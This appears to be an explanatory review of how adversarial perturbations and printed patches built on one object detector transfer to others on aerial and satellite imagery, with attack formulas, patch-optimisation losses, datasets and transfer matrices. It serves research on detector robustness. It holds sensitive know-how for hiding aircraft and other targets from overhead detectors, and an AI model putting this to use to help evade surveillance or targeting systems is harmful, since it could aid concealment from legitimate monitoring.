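# Transfer of adversarial perturbations between aerial and satellite object detectors

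## What does it mean for an attack to transfer from one overhead-image detector to another?

An object detector is a program that marks where each object is in a picture and names its class. Detectors are widely used on overhead imagery, the pictures that satellites, aircraft and drones take. Li, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, list monitoring, urban planning and precision agriculture among the applications of this kind of detection. Almost all detectors of the past decade are deep neural networks. Someone who knows how such a network computes its answer can work out a change to the picture, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the answer wrong. The perturbation may be faint noise across the whole picture, or a garish printed square next to a parked aircraft.

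An attacker needs a detector to compute the perturbation, but usually cannot use the one that will process the image, because its operator keeps it private. The attacker therefore computes the perturbation on a substitute, the surrogate model. The attack transfers if the perturbation also fools the detector that processes the image, the victim model. A transfer percentage means little unless the reader knows how much the two detectors differ and what the experimenter counted as a success.

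### What a detector puts out

A detector returns a list of boxes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes each box with four numbers (the position of a corner, the height and the width) and a class label. The label comes from the class scores, one probability for each class the detector can recognize. Many detectors also compute an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object.

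An attacker can target any of these outputs. Lowering the objectness scores removes objects from the list, and raising them produces boxes around nothing. Raising the score of a wrong class can make the detector label a ship as a bridge, for example. Changing the four box numbers leaves the object on the list but in the wrong place or at the wrong size. Most work on overhead imagery tries to make objects vanish. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tried to hide aircraft by lowering objectness alone, since lowering the score for "aircraft" tends to raise the score for some other class.

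The raw list usually contains several near-identical boxes for one object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and discards others that overlap it too much. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones.

All this is harder with overhead images than with street-level photographs. Xia, Bai and colleagues (2017), in *DOTA*, counted an average of 67 objects per image in their aerial dataset, against about 7 in COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs. More than half of the aerial objects were between 10 and 50 pixels high. They also point in every direction, so many overhead detectors predict rotated boxes instead of upright ones. Small objects also limit the attacker, because a patch that covers a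 fifth of a 30-by-30-pixel vehicle has only 180 pixels.

### How detectors reach their boxes

Nearly every detector has a backbone, which turns the pixels into feature maps, and a head, which turns the feature maps into boxes. Feature maps are grids of numbers that record edges, textures and shapes. For years the usual backbone was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image; ResNet is the common example. Detector families differ mainly in the head.

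Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them. The best known is Faster R-CNN. Its region proposal network lays template boxes of several sizes and shapes, called anchors, over the feature map, then gives each one an objectness score and adjusts its coordinates. The second stage assigns each proposal to an object class or to background and refines its box again (*A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning*, 2026).

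One-stage detectors skip the proposals. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") divides the image into a grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is used to detect it. Each cell predicts several boxes, with confidence scores and class probabilities, in a single pass through the network. SSD, another early one-stage design, similarly makes predictions from default boxes on feature maps of several resolutions. Li and colleagues wrote in 2019 that two-stage detectors were more accurate and one-stage detectors were faster.

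YOLO versions such as YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv7 predict boxes from anchors, while YOLOv8 and its successors do not. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdvYOLO*, found that perturbations from anchor-based versions transferred poorly to anchor-free ones, so the shared name "YOLO" is a poor guide to how similar two detectors are.

A third family does away with anchors and with non-maximum suppression altogether. It goes back to DETR, the "detection transformer" of Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. A transformer is a network built on attention, an operation that lets every part of the input influence every other part. In DETR a CNN backbone extracts features, a transformer processes them, and a fixed number of learned vectors, the object queries, each yield either one box with a class or the answer "no object". Training pairs predictions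 with true objects one to one, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\left(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th entry in the list of true objects (padded with "no object" to $N$ entries), $\hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}$ is the prediction that the pairing $\sigma$ assigns to it, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ grows as the predicted class and box differ more from the true ones. Each true object gets exactly one prediction, so duplicate boxes count as errors and the network learns not to produce them.

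The number of queries $N$ has to exceed the number of objects in the image, which is demanding because a DOTA image can hold up to 2,000. The original DETR was also weaker than Faster R-CNN on small objects. Later versions are nonetheless used on overhead images. *CGEarthEye* (2025), a model trained on Jilin-1 satellite images, uses DETR-type heads for both upright and rotated boxes. Two-stage heads also remain common. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) uses Oriented R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN by default for the same kind of task.

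Papers use the phrase "transformer-based detector" for two different things. Nguyen and colleagues mean the DETR type, while Lian and colleagues mean Swin Transformer, which is a backbone. *Swin Transformer* (2021) introduced a network that computes attention only inside small windows and shifts those windows so that information can pass between them. According to the survey *Semantic Segmentation using Vision Transformers* (2023), its feature maps have resolutions close to those of ResNet, so it can replace a ResNet backbone. A two-stage detector with a Swin backbone is still a two-stage detector, and the original DETR has a CNN backbone. An attack that transfers from a ResNet detector to a Swin-backbone detector therefore works despite a change in how the network extracts features, but this is not evidence that it would work against DETR's way of producing boxes.

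### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its weights, the numbers learned in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to attack without them. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model and applies it unchanged to the victim. Alternatively, the attacker can send images to the victim, record its outputs and use them to estimate which changes worsen its performance.

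Papers define "black-box" differently. Nguyen and colleagues use the term only when the detection algorithm changes, and call a change of backbone, training set or resolution "gray-box", meaning partial knowledge. Lian and colleagues call an attack black-box whenever the surrogate and victim are different models. They tested ten detectors, which gives 90 such pairings, but five of the ten are YOLOv5 in different sizes, so 20 of the 90 pairings match one size of YOLOv5 with another. An attacker who has a smaller version of the victim's model is in a better position than the term "black-box" suggests.

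### How an attack computes the perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(x, y)\right)$$

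The clean image is $x$, the attacked image $x^{*}$, the correct answer $y$ and the loss $L$. The gradient $\nabla_{x} L$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The sign function keeps only the direction, so the attack moves every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This amount is the budget, and keeping it small makes the change hard to notice.

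A single step relies on the gradient at the clean image, which may point the wrong way once the image has moved. Iterated attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

$$x^{*}_{0} = x, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(x^{*}_{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $t$ is the step number, and the clip operation limits each pixel's total change from the original to $\epsilon$. Mei and colleagues give the same update for iterative FGSM and for projected gradient descent (PGD), the name that appears most often. Dai and colleagues ran 25 steps with $\alpha = 1/255$ and $\epsilon = 20/255$, where 255 is the maximum brightness. A pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after 20 steps, and clipping keeps it there for the remaining five.

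These formulas produce whole-image perturbations, which alter the picture file after the camera has taken it. An adversarial patch works differently. It may take any colour, but only inside a confined area:

$$x^{*} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

The mask $M$ is the size of the image, with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere; $p$ is the pattern; and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the image inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged. Lian and colleagues began with random colours and pasted the pattern onto every aircraft in a set of images, scaled to the size of the aircraft. They froze the detector's weights and adjusted $p$, over up to 600 passes through the images, until the average objectness score fell. In a second series, they placed the patches beside the aircraft. Because one pattern has to work for every aircraft, such a patch is also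 a universal perturbation, which needs no new computation for a new image.

A white-box attack computes $x^{*}$ from the victim's own loss $L$, while a transfer attack uses the surrogate's loss and leaves the victim out of the calculation. The effect of $x^{*}$ on the victim then depends on what the two networks have in common.

### Five kinds of transfer

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish five things that can change between building a perturbation and using it. The image can change, for example when a patch is applied to an aircraft that was not in the training images. The resolution also often changes in overhead work, because operators cut or shrink large scenes before detection. *CGEarthEye* resizes images to 784 pixels a side, while *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* uses tiles of 1,024. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which alters a fine-grained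 perturbation before it reaches the network.

The victim may also be trained on a different dataset, or use a different backbone with the same kind of head. Finally, the detector type may change, for example from SSD to YOLO or to the two-stage Faster R-CNN.

Outside the laboratory, several of these would change at once, but experiments tend to vary fewer. Lian and colleagues trained their detectors on DOTA and built their patches on images from another dataset, RSOD. The patches transferred from one detector to another, but every surrogate was trained on the same dataset as its victim. An attacker who has to guess what data an operator used does not have that advantage.

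### The datasets

Five public collections recur in this research. The counts for DOTA come from Xia and colleagues, the rest from Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Objects | Classes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 2,806 | 188,282 | 15 | Aerial and satellite scenes up to about 4,000 pixels a side, with rotated boxes |
| DIOR | 23,463 | 190,288 | 20 | Scenes of 800 by 800 pixels, each pixel covering 0.5 to 30 metres of ground |
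| RSOD | 976 | 6,950 | 4 | Aircraft (4,993 of the objects), oil tanks, overpasses and playgrounds |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 800 | 3,775 | 10 | Aircraft, ships, storage tanks, vehicles, bridges, harbours and sports grounds |
| HRSC2016 | 1,070 | 2,976 | 1 | Ships, from Google Earth |

*Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021) presents a larger second version of DOTA, with 11,268 images and nearly 1.8 million objects in 18 classes. Two papers that report results on "DOTA" may therefore have used different images.

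Attack experiments often use only a small part of these collections. Dai and colleagues tested on 160 images from NWPU VHR-10, 27 of which contained no target. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on aircraft detection, used 100 DIOR images with 407 aircraft. Samples of this size are too small to justify reporting success rates to two decimal places.

### Measuring success

The standard score for a detector is average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is calculated for each class, and mean average precision (mAP) is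 the mean over all classes. Nguyen and colleagues instead use AP for the average over classes and mAP for an average over several IoU thresholds.

The IoU threshold makes a large difference to a detector's score. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that an unattacked YOLOv5 detector has an mAP of 96.7% on radar imagery at a threshold of 0.5, but 69.1% when averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which reward tightly fitting boxes.

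Dai and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of the clean score that an attack removes:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{attack}}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.80 on clean images and 0.26 on attacked ones. It keeps 32.5% of its clean mAP, so the ASR is 67.5%. The ASR measures the relative drop in mAP, not the share of objects that go undetected. False alarms also lower mAP, and so do misplaced boxes, especially under the strict thresholds that Dai and colleagues include. A poor detector whose mAP falls from 0.40 to 0.13 has the same ASR.

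Other papers define ASR differently. *ColorFD* counts individual targets, which the attack aims to make disappear, and reports AP separately. The radar paper reports no single success rate. It gives mAP, the share of real objects missed, and the number of false alarms per image. Success rates from different papers are comparable only where the definitions match.

For transfer, Dai and colleagues average the ASR over all victims other than the surrogate and name the result the attack transfer rate (ATR):

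$$\mathrm{ATR}_{x} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \neq x} \mathrm{ASR}_{i,x}$$

Here $x$ is the surrogate, $N$ is the number of victims, and $\mathrm{ASR}_{i,x}$ is the success rate of perturbations from $x$ against victim $i$. If the rates against three victims are 90%, 40% and 20%, the ATR is 50%, which matches none of the individual rates. The ATR also depends on which victims are chosen, since detectors closely related to the surrogate raise the average.

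A patch on top of an aircraft hides part of it, as a plain sheet of cardboard would. Tests of patches therefore also need a noise control, which is a patch of the same area filled with random pixels. Lian and colleagues set each detector's AP on clean images to 100%. Random noise on the aircraft lowered AP to 94% for YOLOv2 and 76% for SSD. The patch they had optimised on SSD itself lowered SSD's AP to 25%, so noise of the same size would account for about a third of that loss. They ran no noise control for patches beside the aircraft, reasoning that these cover nothing. The control would still have been useful there, because a bright square next to an aircraft may disturb a detector whatever its pattern.

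## Why would a perturbation built on one detector fool another?

A perturbation that fools a detector it wasn't computed on must act on something the two detectors have in common. Researchers have looked for this in the gradients of the two networks, in the visual cues that networks learn from similar data, and in the backbones that many detectors share. Most of the theory comes from image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Detectors have additional parts, some of which make the attack harder.

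### Aligned gradients

The simplest explanation needs only the slope of the loss at the clean image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss and $\hat{g}$ the gradient of the surrogate's. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the victim's loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot g$$

The product $\delta \cdot g$ multiplies each pixel's change by the victim's gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. Suppose the perturbation may have a total length of $\epsilon$ (the square root of the summed squares of all changes, not the per-pixel limit used by FGSM). The attacker raises the surrogate's loss fastest by moving along the surrogate's gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\, \hat{g} / \lVert \hat{g} \rVert$. The victim's loss then rises by

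$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\, \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert} = \epsilon\, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along $g$ itself and gain $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer: all of it if the gradients point the same way, none if they are at right angles. The derivation comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

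Suppose an image has three pixels, the surrogate's gradient is (2, 1, 2), with length 3, and the victim's is (4, −4, 2), with length 6. A perturbation of length $\epsilon = 0.3$ along the surrogate's gradient is (0.2, 0.1, 0.2). It raises the victim's loss by 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while a white-box attack of the same length would raise it by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The ratio, 0.44, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Brightening the middle pixel reduces the attack's effect because it raises the surrogate's loss but lowers the victim's. FGSM transfers less well here because it changes every pixel by the same amount. With steps of 0.1, it raises the victim's loss by 0.2, compared with 1.0 when FGSM uses the victim's own gradient.

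The formula also contains $\lVert g \rVert$, the victim's own sensitivity, so a victim with a steep loss suffers more from any surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on small problems, such as telling handwritten eights from nines and spotting Android malware. Attacks transferred better between models whose gradients had higher cosines. Simpler surrogates also transferred better on average, since their loss changed less when the training sample changed. These findings are correlational, but *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports an intervention. Training a classifier to make its gradients more nearly perpendicular to a reference model's reduced the transfer of attacks.

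The formula is harder to reconcile with results from large networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By the formula, a transfer attack should have 1 to 4% of the white-box effect. But perturbations built on one of these classifiers left the others correct on only 5 to 39% of 100 images that they had all classified correctly before.

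Part of the explanation is that a cosine of 0.02 is well above chance. Two random directions in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.003. The perturbations were also large, and a large enough perturbation can fool a second detector even if its direction is only weakly aligned. Their root-mean-square change was about 23 on the 255-level brightness scale. Changes below 2 were enough to fool the surrogate but transferred poorly.

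At that distance, though, the straight-line approximation is no longer reliable, and where the decision boundaries lie matters more. These are the surfaces in image space where a model's answer changes. Liu and colleagues found that the boundaries of different classifiers lined up well even though their gradients did not. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the boundaries of two digit classifiers were closer to each other than to the images. A perturbation that crosses one boundary with some margin will then often cross the other.

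According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), the two models' gradients can drift further apart after the first few steps of an iterated attack, so later steps may exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. Transfer depends on both the surrogate's smoothness and its similarity to the victim, and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a trade-off between the two. The cosine is still used, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) notes that it counts every pixel, including the many that barely affect adversarially trained models. It is reasonable for choosing a surrogate but does not predict well how many images will fool the victim.

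### Fragile features learned from the same data

None of this explains why two separately trained networks should have aligned gradients at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the alignment to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that computes a number from an image. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

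$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if some of this correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is fragile (the paper's term is "non-robust"). Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns fragile features as well as sturdy ones. A second network trained on similar data is likely to learn many of the same features, and a perturbation that reverses them misleads both networks. Shared features can also explain why the gradients align. If a network's score is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is the same weighted sum of the features' gradients, so each shared feature contributes a common part to both networks' gradients.

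In the main experiment, the researchers perturbed each training image slightly until a classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new classifier trained only on these images still got 63.3% of normal test images right on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy was 43.7% when a fixed rule determined the wrong class, which made the visible content actively misleading.

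To test whether the theory explains transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones ResNet-50 perturbations fooled most often. The results could have contradicted the theory but instead supported it, although five architectures are a small sample.

Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use fragile features, so such features cannot be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. But his examples did not transfer, which is consistent with the theory that fragile features explain transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports results that are harder to reconcile with this theory. The fragile features of an ordinary classifier were barely usable by networks trained with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without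 labels, and adversarial examples barely transferred between the training methods. Fragile features may therefore be shortcuts specific to a training method more than properties of the images. If so, a detector with a backbone pretrained on unlabelled satellite images should be harder to fool with perturbations built on a surrogate with a conventional backbone, unless later training on labelled boxes removes the difference.

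Two papers offer an explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that this overlap is enough to create adversarial examples, and that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds experiments on a small ResNet and reinterprets the mislabelled-image result, arguing that the perturbations carry interfering combinations of useful features. Either account suggests that an attacker would do better to train the surrogate on data like the victim's.

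### Shared backbones

Developers usually start a detector's backbone from published weights, often from an ImageNet classifier, and then train the whole detector on their own images. Two detectors with different heads may therefore start with identical filters and keep many of the same fragile features.

Results on classifiers are mixed about whether perturbations transfer better between similar architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between some closely related architectures and attributes it to similar feature extractors. But in 2016 tests by Liu and colleagues, VGG-16, an older and quite different network, was a slightly better surrogate against ResNet-50 than either of the larger ResNets.

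In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) built perturbations on each of eight detectors and tested them on the other seven, using everyday photographs from COCO. They added noise only inside the boxes that each detector predicted. The table converts some of their mAP scores into attack success rates.

| Surrogate | Against YOLOv8x | Against Faster R-CNN | Against RetinaNet | Against Swin detector |
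|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (smallest YOLOv8) | 26% | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| YOLOv8x (largest YOLOv8) | – | 81% | 84% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65% | – | 97% | 61% |
| RetinaNet | 55% | 92% | – | 51% |
| Swin detector | 64% | 59% | 62% | – |

Perturbations built on Faster R-CNN fooled RetinaNet almost completely, and vice versa. Faster R-CNN has two stages and RetinaNet has one, but both had a ResNet-50 backbone. Perturbations built on either were much less effective against the Swin detector. This supports the shared-backbone explanation but doesn't prove it, because Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet also both use anchors, and the experiment did not vary the backbone while keeping the head fixed.

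The paper highlights perturbations built on YOLOv8x, which had success rates of 80.44% against Faster R-CNN, 84.37% against RetinaNet and 73.61% against the Swin detector. (The table has 81% for Faster R-CNN because the paper gives two clean scores for that detector, 27.2 and 27.9.) Pham and colleagues suggest that large models yield perturbations that affect features common to many backbones. But the YOLOv8x perturbations may simply have been stronger, because the attack had no fixed budget and kept adding noise until the surrogate stopped finding objects, which took longer on larger models. On one sample photograph, the measured distortion was 0.0004 for YOLOv8n and 0.0564 for YOLOv8x, about 140 times as much. The tests also used a confidence threshold of 0.5, so a perturbation could remove a detection just by lowering its score below that.

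### From CNN detectors to transformers and back

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents LGP, an attack designed to run on any detector. For each object, LGP picks the candidate boxes with the best overlap and the highest scores, then pushes their classes towards "background" while distorting their sizes and positions. On COCO, perturbations built on Faster R-CNN lowered mAP by 74% on TOOD, a one-stage CNN detector, but by only 57% on Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR. Perturbations built on TOOD lowered mAP by 65% on Faster R-CNN and 60% on Deformable DETR.

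Transfer in the other direction seems to have been much weaker. The paper's row for Deformable DETR as surrogate looks misprinted, because the detector's score under its own perturbations does not match the one given elsewhere in the paper. If the columns are merely out of order, perturbations built on Deformable DETR removed only about a quarter of each CNN detector's mAP.

The paper concludes that there is a large gap between CNN and transformer detectors, and that perturbations built on two-stage surrogates transfer better. The second conclusion is less secure, because one-stage TOOD did slightly better than two-stage Faster R-CNN against Deformable DETR, the victim common to both CNN surrogates. The matrix from Pham and colleagues supports the advantage of two-stage surrogates more clearly. Faster R-CNN was a better surrogate than RetinaNet against every size of YOLOv8 and against the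 Swin detector, and both surrogates had the same type of backbone.

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, tested four versions of the original DETR and one Faster R-CNN. Their transfer rate is the victim's loss of AP divided by the surrogate's, not the attack success rate, so 100% means that both lost equally. On COCO, PGD perturbations built on the DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone transferred to the other three DETRs at rates of 106 to 109% and to Faster R-CNN at 54.8%.

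PGD is the better choice for an attacker who wants to blind Faster R-CNN, although the paper concludes that one-step FGSM transfers to it best. FGSM does have the highest transfer rate, 66.9% from the same surrogate, which fits the idea that extra steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. But that rate is relative to the harm done to the surrogate, and FGSM lowered the surrogate's AP by only 0.127, compared with 0.325 for PGD. Multiplying these drops by the transfer rates gives Faster R-CNN an AP loss of about 0.08 under FGSM and 0.18 under PGD.

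On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for driving research, transfer rates to Faster R-CNN were higher, at 78 to 86% for PGD. Faster R-CNN's AP could also fall further there, since its clean AP was 0.553, against 0.378 for the ResNet-50 DETR. The 77.6% transfer rate from the ResNet-50 DETR surrogate corresponds to an attack success rate of 47%.

These results count against a simple version of the backbone explanation. The Faster R-CNN in this study had a ResNet-50 backbone, yet on COCO the two DETRs with ResNet-50 were no better as FGSM surrogates against it (66.9% and 70.0%) than the two with ResNet-101 (70.5% and 71.4%). Backbones of the same type can learn different features when trained with different heads.

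### What obstructs transfer between detectors

An attack on a classifier has one output to corrupt, whereas a detector may produce thousands of candidate boxes. Detector designs also differ in how they compute boxes from pixels.

Region proposals are one such difference. Several early attacks manipulated the region proposal network directly, so they cannot be run on a detector without one. The resulting perturbations can still transfer to such a detector. Li, Xu and colleagues used one of these attacks, DAG, on Faster R-CNN and tested the images on FCOS, which has neither proposals nor anchors. The mAP of FCOS fell from 54.0 to 10.6, a slightly larger drop than their own generic attack caused.

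Anchors also change what the network learns, which can weaken transfer but does not reliably block it. An anchor-based head predicts corrections to template boxes, while an anchor-free head predicts a box directly from a point in the image, so the gradients of the box coordinates have different meanings. Dai and colleagues saw poor transfer from anchor-based to anchor-free YOLO versions. In the COCO matrix, however, perturbations built on the anchor-based Faster R-CNN removed 65% of the mAP of the anchor-free YOLOv8x.

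The training loss affects transfer because a detector's gradient is the sum of terms for class, box coordinates and often objectness, which can push a pixel in opposite directions. Detectors weight these terms differently, so two networks with similar features may still have poorly aligned total gradients. An attack that follows one detector's loss closely therefore transfers less well to other detectors. Nazeri and colleagues designed an attack around DETR's intermediate losses. It kept 87 to 99.5% of its effect on other DETRs but only 43.5% on Faster R-CNN, below all three standard attacks from the same surrogate.

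Duplicate boxes give the victim more than one chance to detect an object. If an attack suppresses the top box, a neighbouring box that non-maximum suppression would have discarded can take its place, so the attacker has to suppress the whole cluster. Suppose the victim has ten candidate boxes for a ship and a perturbation suppresses each with a probability of 90%. If the outcomes were independent, all ten would be suppressed only 35% of the time. In practice, neighbouring boxes use much the same features and tend to fail together, which helps the attacker. DETR does not produce such clusters, so an attack built on it is not optimized to suppress the near-duplicates that Faster R-CNN produces.

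### What could differ in overhead images

Li, Xu and colleagues also tested LGP on DOTA. Perturbations built on Oriented R-CNN, a two-stage detector for rotated boxes, removed 70% of the mAP of S²A-Net, a one-stage detector, and 62% of the mAP of AO2-DETR, a transformer. Perturbations built on AO2-DETR removed only 38 to 39% of the mAP of the two CNN detectors. The transformer was again the weakest surrogate, though this experiment compared three detectors, while the patch experiments by Lian and colleagues compared ten.

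Small objects could make transfer easier or harder. A vehicle 16 pixels long offers few cues, so two detectors may have to rely on the same ones, which would help transfer. But it also leaves few pixels for the perturbation.

Detectors may rely on context, such as the road under a car or the apron around an aircraft, and an attacker can use that context too. When Li, Xu and colleagues confined a PGD attack on Oriented R-CNN to the pixels of the objects, the detector's mAP was 54.4, compared with 10.0 under the unrestricted attack and 83.3 on clean images. Most of the damage had therefore depended on changes outside the objects. The attack was white-box, so the test did not measure transfer. Confining the attack to the objects also removed most of the area it could change, so the result does not show how much the detector relies on context. Still, it suggests that perturbations would transfer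 poorly between a surrogate and a victim that use surroundings differently.

Because objects in aerial images can point in any direction, many aerial detectors have heads that predict an angle or use rotated features, and these heads vary considerably. With the same settings and the same type of backbone, white-box LGP reduced Oriented R-CNN to an mAP of 4.0 but left three other two-stage aerial detectors at 21 to 23. If the head makes this much difference when the attacker has the victim's weights, it probably matters in transfer as well. Orientation also makes it harder to design patches and universal perturbations, because they have to work on aircraft pointing in every direction, while a perturbation computed separately for each image does not.

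Unlike ordinary photographs, large aerial and satellite scenes are cut into tiles, often with some overlap so that an object on a seam appears whole in at least one tile. The detector processes an aircraft in the overlap twice, at different positions and with different surroundings, and the attack has to succeed both times. An attacker who doesn't know where the cuts fall can't optimise for the exact crops that the victim will process. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the surrogate and the victim the same images, so their DOTA results don't reflect this difficulty.

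## How well do adversarial patches transfer between detector families trained on aerial images?

Lian and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed test of patch transfer on overhead images. They trained ten detectors on DOTA: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, five sizes of YOLOv5 (YOLOv5n to YOLOv5x), SSD, Faster R-CNN and a detector with a Swin backbone. They built one patch on each detector, using aircraft from RSOD, and tested every patch on all ten. A patch placed on the aircraft lowered the other nine detectors' AP by an average of 25 percentage points more than random noise of the same size did. Individual losses ranged from 3 to 85 points and depended far more on which detector was attacked than on which one the patch was built on.

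### Building and scoring the patches

The optimisation adjusts the pattern to minimise a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{tv}} + \beta L_{\text{nps}}, \qquad L_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(\text{obj})$$

Here $n$ is the number of boxes left after non-maximum suppression, and $P_i(\text{obj})$ is the objectness score of box $i$. The total variation $L_{\text{tv}}$ adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns that survive being photographed. The non-printability score $L_{\text{nps}}$ measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. Lian and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2.5 and $\beta$ to 0.01. They also randomly varied the pattern's rotation, scale and lighting at each step.

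An aircraft whose score falls below the detection threshold of 0.4 drops out of the average, so the optimisation then concentrates on the aircraft still detected. An older loss, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed to hide people from YOLOv2, lowers only the highest score in the image. Lian and colleagues report that their average works faster and usually better, but the transfer results are mixed. With YOLOv3 as surrogate, the new loss lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 35%, compared with 64% for the old loss. With Faster R-CNN as surrogate, the old loss reduced AP more on all seven YOLO detectors.

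Lian and colleagues scored each victim detector against its own detections on clean images, so every detector has a clean AP of 100%. Aircraft that a detector already missed therefore cannot count as successes for the attacker. However, a false alarm on a clean image becomes an "object" that the detector is supposed to find again, and a detector with many detections just above the threshold will look fragile. The scores also don't measure how good each detector was before the attack.

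### The matrix

The table covers six of the ten detectors. Each cell gives the victim's AP in percent, first with the patch on the aircraft and then with the patch beside it. A lower AP means a stronger attack.

| Patch built on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5x | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Swin detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 6 / 21 | 66 / 72 | 78 / 67 | 69 / 42 | 48 / 48 | 86 / 69 |
| YOLOv3 | 19 / 55 | 59 / 65 | 75 / 68 | 35 / 46 | 29 / 49 | 83 / 58 |
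| YOLOv5x | 9 / 53 | 66 / 66 | 74 / 63 | 55 / 40 | 40 / 49 | 84 / 65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 14 / 53 | 77 / 72 | 85 / 74 | 33 / 30 | 34 / 49 | 80 / 58 |
| SSD | 28 / 45 | 73 / 69 | 82 / 67 | 31 / 43 | 25 / 45 | 79 / 63 |
| Swin detector | 66 / 47 | 81 / 72 | 86 / 70 | 30 / 47 | 34 / 52 | 74 / 58 |
| Random noise | 94 / – | 95 / – | 97 / – | 81 / – | 76 / – | 89 / – |

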